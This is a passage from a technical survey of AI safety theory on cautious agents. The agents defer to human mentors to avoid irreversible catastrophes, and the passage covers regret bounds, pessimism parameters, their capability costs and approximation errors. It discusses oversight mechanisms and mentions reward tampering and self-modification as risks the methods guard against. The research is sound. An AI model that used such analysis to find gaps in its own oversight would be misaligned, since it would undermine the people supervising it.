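where $C$ is an unspecified constant, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost. The regret is the difference in value, from the very first step, between the best possible policy and the agent's. If the agent's horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the typical number of deferrals grows only tenfold. The bound takes a long time to become useful, though. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar t = 1$, it drops below the trivial value of 1 only for horizons beyond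 64 million steps, even if $C$ is 1.

Kosoy's agent can do much better than its mentor. The mentor who flips a coin between rewards of 1 and 1/2 is sane for any $\epsilon$ below 1/2. Cohen and Hutter could guarantee their agent only slightly more than the mentor's average of 0.75, while Kosoy's agent gets close to 1 when its horizon is long enough. It consults the mentor about which actions are safe and uses the known rewards to choose among them.

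This makes the word "never" in the definition of sanity important. The check in step 2 treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it with any positive probability, even one in a billion. Suppose a human driver swerves into oncoming traffic that rarely, and all the remaining hypotheses allow for it. If the agent then draws a wrong hypothesis in which swerving looks rewarding, it can swerve without deferring. The cautious imitator is safer in this respect because it copies how likely the mentor is to take each action, as well as which actions are possible.

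*New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, mentions results that Kosoy left out for lack of space. Under certain assumptions, neither the agent nor the mentor will ever cause tampering with the agent's rewards or the mentor's advice. The protection from traps also covers harmful self-modification. According to the announcement, the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

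### Limiting the total risk of catastrophe

Kosoy's agent has to update and compare all its hypotheses, which is impractical when there are very many. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced hypotheses about the world with a measure of how similar two situations are.

In each of $T$ rounds, their agent observes an input $x_t$, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action $a_t$ or asks the mentor to choose. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the action causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all the rounds safely, and the agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor's:

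$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Learning theory usually aims for an *average* loss per round that goes to 0, which is too weak when one mistake can be fatal. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the total regret $R_T$ and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to 0 as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

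The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how probable it was. It learns entirely from the mentor's choices, so the guarantee can cover harm that does not appear in the agent's observations, which Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events cannot. But the mentor must choose based on the same input that the agent sees.

To apply the mentor's advice to new inputs, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. For some constant $L$, and for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

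$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The left-hand side is the change in safety if the agent faces $x$ but does what the mentor would do in $x'$. Suppose a doctor has recommended leaving alone a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the agent now sees a 3.1 mm spot. If $L$ is 0.1 per millimetre, following the old advice adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk.

The assumption fails if distance means difference in size and the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or $L$, but it must accurately measure how far a new input is from earlier ones. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

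### Why similarity is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with local generalization, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of requests for help goes to 0 is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly avoid.

Their proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so advice about one section doesn't help in the next. At the borders between sections, both actions are safe, so the payoffs change gradually and local generalization holds.

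Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help, with $L = 1$. At least 9,000 sections never receive any advice, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but after 450,000 of them the agent has about a one in 77,000 chance of having survived. This result depends on the number of sections, because with a million sections the wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent could choose it every time and still have about a 60 per cent or greater chance of surviving.

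The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive results rule this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite *VC dimension* $d$. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1. The cut-off can be set to give either answer for a single spot, but no cut-off gives "operate" for the smaller of two spots and "don't operate" for the larger.

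The inputs must also be somewhat random. An adversary who could choose them exactly would keep presenting spots near the cut-off, and the agent could keep making mistakes forever. *Smoothness* prevents this by limiting the probability of any set of inputs to $1/\sigma$ times its probability under some fixed distribution. Without smoothness, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes even such an adversary can force. This requirement is stricter, and the cut-off rules don't meet it.

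### How the agent decides when to ask

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of the algorithm. The agent asks for help in about $k$ randomly chosen rounds to train a standard learning program that predicts the mentor's choice. In every round, the agent also looks for an earlier input, within distance $\delta$ of the current one, for which it recorded the mentor choosing the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks for help.

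Under local generalization, a wrong prediction that passes this test adds at most $L\delta$ to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most $L\delta$ times the number of wrong predictions. If each input consists of $n$ numbers, the best choices for $k$ and $\delta$ give

$$\text{added risk} = O\Big(L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\big(d\ln T+\tfrac1\sigma\big)\Big), \qquad \text{requests} = O\Big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d+\tfrac1\sigma+D^n\big)\Big)$$

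where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs. The original algorithm reduced the risk slightly faster, in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ apart from a logarithm, but needed more requests.

If $n$, $d$, $L$ and $\sigma$ all equal 1 and the unknown constants are left out, the agent makes a few hundred mistakes over a million rounds. Each adds a risk of at most 0.001, so the total added risk could still exceed 30 per cent. Over a trillion rounds, the agent makes about 20,000 mistakes, but each adds at most one in a million, so the total is at most about 2 per cent. Training the predictor takes 3 per cent of the rounds in the shorter run and 0.1 per cent in the longer one.

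The designers choose $\delta$ for the planned number of rounds, so an agent that will run for longer has to be stricter from the beginning. The agent doesn't become safer just by running for longer.

### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. Plaut and colleagues therefore apply the same algorithm to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and possible traps. They let the mentor and the agent start in the same state and compare their total rewards:

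$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s^m_t$ is the state the mentor would have reached alone, and $s_t$ is the state the agent has reached. If the agent enters a trap on the first step and the mentor would not have, the agent's regret grows in every later round. The regret also includes losses from leaving the mentor in a bad situation, such as an accident in the laboratory that happens because the agent left an airlock door open before the mentor took over.

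The proof splits the regret into the cost of being in worse states and the cost of taking worse actions in them. The agent never uses the payoffs, so the earlier risk bound holds for every suitable payoff function at once. The researchers can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving to particular states. This shows that, at every step, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states is close to the mentor's. The resulting loss of reward is at most $T$ times the earlier bound on added risk, and the total regret is

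$$O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d\ln T+\tfrac1\sigma\big)\Big)$$

which grows more slowly than $T$. The number of requests has the same bound as before.

Local generalization now has to hold for the probabilities of the next state, which is a strong requirement. In a deterministic world, two actions lead either to the same next state or to completely different ones, so if two states are less than $1/L$ apart, the mentor's choices in them must be interchangeable. A driver who passes an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from a position a centimetre away would violate this unless $L$ is very large.

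The agent also ignores rewards, so it cannot deliberately improve on its mentor. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this difference from Kosoy's agent. They also write that her regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but her published bound contains the number of hypotheses instead.

### Learning when there is nobody to ask

A mentor may not always be available. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can only *commit* (follow an existing policy) or *abstain*. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs and is positive for one fully familiar input, the origin. Inputs further from the origin are less familiar.

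The agent abstains whenever an input is more than about $\ln T$ from the origin. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes and records the average reward from committing in each. It commits in a cube unless

$$\text{average reward} + \text{margin of error} + \text{greatest possible variation within the cube} < 0$$

Suppose that after four attempts the average is −0.5, the margin is 0.8 and the variation is 0.05. Their sum is 0.35, so the agent tries again. After 16 attempts with the same average, the margin has halved to 0.4 and the sum is −0.05, so the agent abstains in that cube from then on.

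The agent is therefore pessimistic about distant inputs and optimistic about nearby ones. This optimism can cause only limited losses because the reward can't fall far below 0 near the origin. At a distance of $\ln T$, the loss is at most $L\ln T$, or about 14 for a million rounds with $L = 1$.

If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret compared with the best choice in every round is

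$$O\Big((L+s^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\cdot P(\|x\|\ge \ln T)\Big)$$

where $s$ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the cost of abstaining on distant inputs. Any fixed distribution produces such inputs more and more rarely as $\ln T$ grows, so the total regret grows more slowly than $T$.

The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension $n$. For a million rounds with the recommended settings, there are about 2,800 cubes in one dimension, 600,000 in two and 44 million in three, so in three dimensions the agent can't visit most of them. Always abstaining has a regret of at most $T$. Ignoring constants, the first term of the bound falls below $T$ only after about 25 million rounds in one dimension and about $10^{99}$ in five.

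No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is too unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at a distance of 1,000 and $L = 1$. In one possible world, committing always earns 1, and in another it earns −999 at that distance. An agent that never commits forgoes a total of 1,000 in the first world, while a single attempt loses 999 in the second. The same dilemma arises for any number of rounds $T$ if the distance is also $T$.

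Caution is necessary even with a fixed distribution. If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because any fixed loss becomes negligible over a long enough run. The model has no traps, and the agent's actions don't affect its later inputs. The model also requires an action that is always safe, which a surgical robot may not have once an operation has begun.

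### What each guarantee requires

| Work | Worlds allowed | What the mentor must provide | Prior over hypotheses? | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | One of $N$ known candidates, with finitely many states | Only safe actions, and an optimal one with probability above $\epsilon$ | Yes | Value lost compared with the best policy; deferrals |
| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe | Inputs with local generalization | Its own choice on request, from a known learnable class of policies | No | Added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor; requests |
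| Plaut and colleagues, earning reward | Infinitely many states, with local generalization | The same | No | Reward lost compared with the mentor; requests |
| Liaw and Plaut | Independent inputs from a fixed distribution, with gradually changing rewards | Nothing, but abstaining must be safe | No | Reward lost compared with the best choice in each round |

Kosoy's bound doesn't depend explicitly on dimension, but it also weakens as worlds become more complicated. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts can produce 1,024 candidate worlds. With $N$ candidate worlds, the horizon at which her bound becomes informative grows at least as fast as $N^6$, which is about $10^{18}$ steps in this case. Describing each state with ten numbers has a similar effect for the reward-earning agent of Plaut and colleagues. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on its average loss per step falls to 0.1 only after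 $10^{22}$ steps. Both agents might learn much faster in practice, especially if they start with recorded demonstrations, which Plaut and colleagues expect would considerably reduce the need for requests for help.

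## What the caution costs in capability

Raising $\beta$ makes the 2020 agent safer, and raising $L$ makes the Golden Handcuffs agent safer. Both changes also delay the point at which the agent can do much without its mentor, and the published formulas are explicit enough to estimate the delay. The parameter values below are illustrative, and the calculations are not the researchers' own.

### How close to 1 the pessimism level has to be

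In Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, the probability that the agent is the first to cause an event $E$ is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$. Suppose the designers want this bound to be 1 per cent, and the check for $E$ adds 20 bits to the program for the true environment, so that $c_E = 2^{-20}$. If the true environment starts with a weight of 1/2, they need

$$1-\beta = 0.01 \times 2^{-20} \times 0.5 \approx 5\times10^{-9}$$

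A single world-model with a posterior of one in 200 million is then enough to veto a plan.

A starting weight of 1/2 is a generous assumption. If the shortest program for the true environment is 100 bits long, about as much data as a 12-letter word, the environment's starting weight is roughly $2^{-100}$, and $1-\beta$ has to be about $10^{-38}$.

When the mentor can supply evidence, these settings restrict the agent less than they appear to. Suppose a procedure always works, but a rival model predicts that it works half the time. The rival starts out as probable as the true model, and each success by the mentor halves its odds relative to the true model. The rival drops out of the plausible set after 7 successes when $1-\beta = 0.01$, after 28 when $1-\beta = 5\times10^{-9}$, and after 127 when $1-\beta = 10^{-38}$.

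Such evidence doesn't count against doomsday models, and every step $n$ has one for the unavoidable event "the step counter has reached $n$". If that model is still plausible at step $n$, the agent must defer. Suppose the check takes 10 bits plus the bits needed to write down $n$, and the agent has learned enough to give the true environment a posterior of 1/2. With $1-\beta = 5\times10^{-9}$, the agent must defer because of these models on about the first thousand steps, and after that only when the step number is unusually simple. With $1-\beta = 10^{-38}$, it must defer on each of the first $6\times10^{30}$ steps, which would take about 200 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

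### A long start under the mentor

Cohen and Hutter would remedy a small $w(\mu)$ by letting the mentor act alone at first. Raising the weight from $2^{-100}$ to 1/2 takes about 100 bits of evidence, meaning that the observations must be about $2^{100}$ times more likely under the truth than under its rivals. If each step supplies a thousandth of a bit on average, the mentor has to act alone for about 100,000 steps. That seems feasible, and it lets the designers use $1-\beta = 5\times10^{-9}$ instead of $10^{-38}$, which removes almost all of the forced deferrals.

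A longer start gains little more because it leaves $c_E$ unchanged. Even an agent certain of the true environment would therefore need $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-8}$.

The estimate also assumes that evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate. A mentor who repeats the same safe routine soon stops producing observations that distinguish between the remaining models. More varied work would produce them, but it would also give the mentor more chances to set a precedent that the designers did not want.

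### How long the Golden Handcuffs agent needs its mentors

The Golden Handcuffs agent defers for safety at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$ times on average. With $L = 2^{20}$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w(\mu) = 2^{-100}$, this is about $7\times10^9$ deferrals, or 230 years at one step per second. This is an upper bound, so the real number could be far smaller.

The random rollouts are easier to predict, because Ebtekar and Cohen fix their schedule in advance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and leaving safety deferrals aside, it works out as follows:

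| Around step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of a rollout | Share of steps on which a mentor acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| $10^9$ | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

Around step $10^6$, for instance, the optimising policy acts for an average of 99 steps between mentor rollouts of 230 steps each. The mentor acts more than half the time until about step 23 million. With $\gamma = 0.999$, rollouts are ten times as long, and the mentor's share doesn't fall to half until about step 72 billion. The work still gets done during a rollout, though only as well as the mentor can do it, and the designers have to pay for the mentor's time. They could schedule fewer rollouts, but the proof of the learning rate uses this schedule.

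The guarantee that the agent catches up with its mentors takes much longer to become informative. The theorem bounds the sum of the squared differences in value between the best mentor and the agent. No single squared difference can exceed 1, so the bound is informative only once the number of steps exceeds it. With one mentor and the same settings, this takes about $3\times10^{43}$ steps, and repairing the flaw in the proof would increase that number. Each doubling of $L$ multiplies it by 64. The agent may learn far faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

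$L = 2^{20}$ is not a cautious setting. To keep the agent from causing a catastrophe $E$ before a mentor does, the theorem requires $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, so the description length of the catastrophe, $K(E)$, and the constant $C$ could total at most 20 bits.

A larger $L$ makes some deferrals unavoidable. Consider the event "an action has been taken", which happens for the $t$th time at step $t$. Suppose the catastrophe takes $d$ more bits to describe than this event, and $L$ is just large enough to meet the requirement. Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on repeated events then implies that the optimising policy can act at step $t$ only if

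$$t\log_2^2(t+1) > 2^d$$

Mentors have to choose every action for about the first 6,500 steps if $d$ is 20, for the first 1.2 billion if $d$ is 40, and for more than the first $10^{26}$ if $d$ is 100. This is because an early step number has a shorter description than the catastrophe, so an agent cautious enough to avoid the catastrophe also treats each early step as dangerously novel.

The designers could shorten the wait by entering recorded demonstrations as the beginning of the agent's history. Ten trillion recorded steps would be enough for $d$ up to about 54. However, a program that detects a real catastrophe could easily need thousands of bits, unless the designers chose a universal computer with the relevant concepts built in.

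Ebtekar and Cohen do not claim to know whether $L$ can be set to suit real tasks. They call for experiments on the trade-off between performance and safety, and for theory to predict whether a good experimental result would generalise.

### Achievements that the agent avoids like catastrophes

Even when the agent acts for itself, its caution about a new event depends on how simple the event is to describe, and good events can be as simple as bad ones. Suppose the events "this action will probably release a pathogen" and "this action will probably complete a working vaccine" have never happened, and the second takes no more bits to describe than the first. Then any $L$ that guarantees that the optimising policy won't be the first to release a pathogen also guarantees that it won't be the first to complete a vaccine. The same is true of the 2020 agent's $\beta$, with high probability instead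 of certainty, if the vaccine's doomsday model has at least as much weight as the pathogen's.

If the vaccine takes more bits to describe, the designers could in principle choose an $L$ large enough to rule out the release but not the vaccine. But they would need to know both description lengths, and there is no reason to expect good outcomes to be more complicated than bad ones.

The same effect can limit gradual improvement. Suppose the laboratory's mentors never get yields above 80 per cent from a process, and the agent works out how to reach 95. Taking an action that will probably bring the yield above 90 per cent would be a simple unprecedented event, so a sufficiently cautious agent will stop short of 90. It may still get past 83.7162 per cent, because that threshold takes more bits to describe. If the yield passes 90 by luck and nothing terrible follows, the evidence against the doomsday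 models weakens the limit. Otherwise the agent has to wait for a mentor to exceed 90 first.

Emergencies create a similar problem. If the only way to put out a fire is to flood the laboratory with gas, and no mentor has ever done that, the agent leaves the decision to a mentor. In the mathematical model, the mentor always acts within the same time step, but a real mentor may be asleep when the fire starts.

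Despite these limits, the agent can still outperform its mentors by choosing the better of two familiar actions more often than they do, as in the coin-flip example, or by noticing regularities they have missed. It is weakest at tasks whose purpose is to do something for the first time.

### Whether an agent is useful at a safe setting

Cohen and Hutter recognised that the agent's value depends heavily on outperforming the mentor, since an imitator could also be expected to match the mentor. They had no theorem showing a large improvement in complex environments, and the only stronger guarantee known, asymptotic optimality, is unsafe. They therefore argued informally that the agent would outperform a human mentor.

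Their first argument starts from an agent with $\beta$ near 0. This agent plans with its most probable world-model and should be close to optimal. People are not close to optimal, so the agent should do much better than a human mentor on most tasks. If performance doesn't fall suddenly as $\beta$ rises, more pessimistic agents should still do modestly better than people.

Performance can fall suddenly in any single decision, as in the four-model example, where the agent gives up the novel action once $\beta$ reaches 0.85. Average performance over many decisions with different switching points could decline smoothly, but it could also collapse if one doomsday model affected most of the agent's options.

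In their second argument, Cohen and Hutter hesitantly suggest that people very often fail to notice and exploit patterns that, given what those people have observed, are 99 per cent likely to be real. By their rule of thumb, a 99 per cent pessimistic agent should exploit these patterns.

Michael Cohen was more doubtful in the blog post that announced the agent. He wrote that it was unclear to him how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. He thought such an agent might never become "particularly superhuman".

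In his summary of the post, Rohin Shah wrote that Cohen had pointed out that a safely pessimistic agent may end up always deferring, which would make it useless. The post does not contain this claim, and under the assumptions of the 2020 paper, the probability of deferring goes to 0 for every $\beta$ below 1. Shah's worry can still be justified in practice, because an agent that has to defer for $6\times10^{30}$ steps will never act for itself during any realistic lifetime.

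With a good head start and $1-\beta = 5\times10^{-9}$, the step counter no longer causes this problem, so the dispute is about what the agent can do once it acts. The argument about 99 per cent patterns doesn't settle this, because at the stricter setting the agent needs patterns that are roughly 99.9999995 per cent certain. Patterns can still reach that level if they are tested repeatedly. Where 7 confirmations would be enough for a 99 per cent pessimist, this agent needs 28, which a laboratory with millions of logged measurements could easily supply. The agent might therefore run a familiar process better than its mentor even at a very high $\beta$. But no amount of data about familiar processes counts against the doomsday model for a first vaccine, so the argument gives no reason to expect the agent to make one.

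Shah also compared pessimism to impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Neither approach requires designers to specify which changes are good. He doubted that any such method could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. The vaccine example supports his doubt in cases where the useful outcome is itself new and simple. A lower $\beta$ may be enough if designers aren't trying to prevent every catastrophe, as Cohen guessed about wireheading.

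*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* raises a different objection to agents that take the minimum over several possible utility functions. Anyone who uses such a minimum needs a good reason to expect it to work. Someone who has that reason could build it into an ordinary Bayesian average, which can also weigh the benefit of caution against other gains.

The same objection applies to the 2020 agent, which takes a minimum over world-models and so ignores how much it could gain if a plausible prediction of disaster is wrong. The Golden Handcuffs agent takes an average instead. Suppose a new method would raise its value from 0.6 to 1, but might bring a reward of $-L$ forever. With $L = 2^{20}$, the agent adopts the method if the probability of disaster is below $0.4/(L+1)$, or about one in 2.6 million. If the method would raise the value only to 0.64, the limit is about one in 26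 million. A larger gain therefore justifies more risk, but because no reward can exceed 1, even an enormous benefit to people can justify only a tiny risk.

### Bolder mentors and more of them

Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more powerful or adventurous mentors might make some of the blocked actions available, if formal verification can show that these mentors are safe. This would work well for harmless new actions, such as switching on the new centrifuge, which a mentor can do under supervision.

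But one demonstration may not be enough. Suppose the event of completing a vaccine takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the catastrophe for which the designers chose $L$. The limit on repeated events then implies that mentors have to complete about 6,500 vaccines before the optimising policy can complete one. Mentors who can do that no longer need the agent's skill, although the agent could still save them a lot of work.

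Having several mentors can help even if none is especially bold, because the agent can combine their skills and do better overall than any one of them. But it has to divide its rollouts among them. With ten equally likely mentors instead of one, the main term in the learning bound is 100 times as large, and the bound takes about a million times as many steps to become informative.

The risks also add up. If each of ten mentors independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing some catastrophe during the agent's lifetime, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. If the mentors have equal weights, one reckless mentor among the ten would also choose about 7 per cent of all actions around step $10^6$.

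Designers would have to verify that the mentor is safe in every situation that the agent or another mentor might leave behind. If they could do this for a mentor capable of developing new vaccines, they could let it develop them without the agent. The proposal is more promising for small extensions of what people already do, such as a mentor that tries new procedures only inside a sealed chamber. A proof of safety would then have to cover the chamber and its controls, which is much easier than covering everything a brilliant researcher might try.

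## Whether the guarantees survive approximation

Both safety theorems assume that the agent weighs infinitely many world-models and calculates their posteriors exactly. A real agent would have to approximate this. Designers might limit it to models that a computer can simulate quickly, train a neural network to approximate its predictions, or use a few networks in place of the plausible set. The safety proofs depend on models with very small probabilities, and these approximations can easily lose those models.

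### Limiting time and memory

Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events already restricts the agent to world-models that a program can simulate within limits on time and memory. The program may use random bits, but it has to produce each observation and reward before it reads the next action.

No program can determine in general whether another program will always meet a deadline, but designers can enforce the deadline with a clock. They could pair each program with a limit, such as $100t^3$ operations by step $t$, and have the resulting model predict a default observation and reward if the program exceeds it. Every model then makes a prediction within a known time.

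If the limit is any polynomial in $t$, the theorem still covers most events a designer might think of, such as "both doors are now open" or "the total catch has passed 10,000 tonnes". It doesn't cover events that take an exhaustive search to detect. Suppose the event is that the agent has sent a message that some $n$-bit key would decrypt into the recipe for a pathogen. Trying all the keys takes up to $2^n$ attempts, so the theorem applies only if a faster test exists.

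The proof has a gap when models are limited to a fixed number of operations per step, as they would be on a real computer. Suppose the limit is a million operations, the true environment needs 950,000, and the check for $E$ needs 100,000. The doomsday model for $E$ has to do both, which takes 1,050,000 operations, so it is excluded from the class. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by assuming that the sum of two permitted limits is also permitted, which is true of polynomials but not of a fixed number of operations. Designers could leave spare capacity, but they would have to know how much computation the true environment takes. If the environment contains another agent of the same kind, it may take too much computation for any of the models to simulate exactly.

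### Why the algorithm is still too slow

Cohen and Hutter's pseudocode goes through the models in order of prior probability. It multiplies each model's prior by the probability that the model gave to the history so far. It can't divide by the total over all models, because there are infinitely many, but the unchecked models can add at most their combined prior to this total. The algorithm therefore keeps checking models until this bound is tight enough to determine which ones make up the plausible set.

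This takes an extremely long time if the observations are hard to predict. Suppose each observation is a fair coin toss. After 100 steps, even the true model assigns the history a probability of only $2^{-100}$. With $\beta = 0.99$, the algorithm can't stop until the combined prior of the unchecked models is about 99 times smaller than that. If each $n$-bit program has a prior of $4^{-n}$, the algorithm has to check about $10^{32}$ programs first.

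Each check can also be slow. The definition of the class only requires a program that generates observations, but Bayes' rule needs the exact probabilities of those observations. If a program uses 100 random bits, the direct way to find these probabilities is to run it on all $2^{100}$ combinations of bits.

The algorithm then plans by listing every possible future up to a horizon beyond which rewards hardly matter. With four actions, two observations and two rewards, each step multiplies the number of futures by 16. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and an accuracy of 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps and there are $3\times10^{26}$ futures. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are about $5\times10^{552}$ futures.

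The deferral rule needs a world-model drawn at random from the posterior. To draw one, the pseudocode picks a random number between 0 and 1, builds a plausible set with that number in place of $\beta$, and takes the last model added. In the four-model example, model B is the last one added whenever the number is between 0.60 and 0.85, so B is drawn 25 per cent of the time, which is its posterior probability.

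Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is tractable only when its model class is very simple, and they published no experiments with it. The closest tests are the small simulations of the guardrail and the cautious imitator, which use similar plausible sets. Ebtekar and Cohen say similar time limits could make their agent computable, but they expect it to be very slow too.

### A new worst case at every step

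The pseudocode is also more pessimistic than the definition of the agent, because it picks the worst model again at every imagined step. With enough models, the difference can be large. Suppose each step is a day and the agent has seven plausible models. Each predicts a reward of 0 on a different day of the week and 1 on all other days, whatever the agent does. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the definition gives every plan a pessimistic value of about 0.85. The pseudocode combines the bad days of all seven models and gives a value of 0, so the zero condition holds and the agent has to defer.

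The pseudocode's pessimistic value is never higher than the definition's, so an agent that follows the pseudocode defers to the mentor at least as readily. In this example the extra caution ends quickly, because one ordinary week refutes all seven models.

The safety proof still works with this change. If the doomsday model is in the plausible set, the pseudocode can choose it at every step after $E$, so an action that completes $E$ still has a value of 0. It is less certain that the performance proof still works, because Cohen and Hutter wrote it for the definition. It can probably be adapted for any finite horizon, because once all the plausible models predict the agent's next few steps almost correctly, switching between them barely changes the predicted value.

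### What a small training error means

To make the calculations feasible, designers could train a network to predict observations and rewards directly. Suwandi's *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, examines which guarantees survive this. It considers episodes of a fixed length and assumes that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\text{data}}_{\xi}\,\|\,P^{\text{data}}_{\rho}\big) \le \eta$$

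Here $\xi$ is the ideal mixture of world-models, $\rho$ is the network, and "data" stands for the policy that chose the actions during training. The left-hand side is the KL divergence, in bits, between the predictions of $\xi$ and $\rho$ for a whole episode.

If the training worlds are drawn from the prior and the loss is the negative log probability of each outcome in bits, this divergence equals the network's avoidable loss. For example, if the ideal mixture loses 500 bits per episode on average and the network loses 500.3, the divergence is 0.3 bits. In practice, developers can measure the network's loss but don't know the ideal mixture's. Suwandi warns that neither a low loss on a test set nor the best result within one family of networks establishes the assumption.

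The assumption can also fail when the mentor acts on information that the data leave out. If the mentor opens a valve only when she smells no gas, a network trained without data about the smell may learn that opening the valve is always safe.

Even a network with no avoidable loss may be wrong about actions that nobody took in training. Suwandi therefore measures coverage by the ratio of how often a situation occurs under the deployed policy to how often it occurs in the training data. If the deployed agent always opens the red valve and this happens in one training episode out of 100, the ratio is 100, and the divergence under the deployed policy can be up to 100 times as large as on the training data. If it never happens in training, the ratio is infinite.

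A single untested action would therefore make a bound based on the highest ratio useless. Suwandi's main bound on value error avoids this:

$$|V^\pi_\xi - V^\pi_\rho| \ \le\ \delta_\pi(c) + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

This holds for any $c \ge 1$ and for returns between 0 and 1. The term $\delta_\pi(c)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ ever enters a situation whose ratio exceeds $c$.

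The proof uses a hybrid world that follows the ideal mixture until the agent reaches a poorly covered situation and follows the network from then on. The hybrid differs from the ideal mixture only in episodes that reach such a situation, which happens with probability $\delta_\pi(c)$. It differs from the network only in well-covered situations, where the total divergence is at most $c\eta$. A standard inequality converts this limit on the divergence into the square-root term.

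With $\eta = 10^{-6}$, $c = 100$ and a one in 1,000 chance of entering a poorly covered situation, the error is at most 0.007. But planning favors policies that the model overrates. In a 20-step version of Suwandi's example, the agent presses the left or right button at each step. Pressing left every time has a true value of 1/4, but the network predicts 3/4. All other sequences have a value of 1/2, which the network predicts correctly. If the button presses in the training data are random, the all-left sequence appears in about one episode in a million, so the network's mistake adds only $8\times10^{-7}$ bits to its training error. The planner still chooses that sequence in every episode and gets 1/4 less than it would from any other.

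### Rare worlds and rare histories

The training error is also an average over worlds, so a network can be very wrong about an improbable one. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied this for a predictor that only observes. In a world with prior weight $w$, the total squared prediction error is at most of order

$$\log_2\frac1w + \frac{\eta}{w}$$

The first term applies even to the ideal predictor. The approximation adds the second term, which multiplies $\eta$ by about a million when the world takes 20 bits to describe.

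When the predictor also guides actions, the rarity of a world and the rarity of an action can multiply. If a world has a weight of one in 1,000 and the agent takes an action that appears in 1 per cent of the data, only one training episode in 100,000 contains both. Suwandi proves that the full penalty factor of 100,000 applies if the history has already revealed which world the agent is in. If all worlds still look alike, only the factor of 100 applies, because episodes from the other worlds are equally useful for training.

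Even for a single universal prior, the penalty comes within a constant factor of the worst case in infinitely many computable worlds, given suitable networks, so it isn't just an artefact of the proof.

The same problem affects predictions in the middle of an episode. If a history $h$ has probability $p(h)$ in training, the network's divergence from then on can be as high as $\eta/p(h)$. Suppose the fire alarm goes off in one training episode out of 10,000. The network could be almost perfect on average and still have an error after the alarm that is 10,000 times its average error. If the alarm never goes off in training, there is no guarantee about what the network predicts after an alarm.

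This is a serious problem for agents that are supposed to be careful in unprecedented situations. It also brings back the dependence on the true environment's complexity that Ebtekar and Cohen's safety guarantee avoided. If the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, a history that identifies it may have a probability of only about $2^{-100}$ under the prior, and the possible error grows as this probability shrinks.

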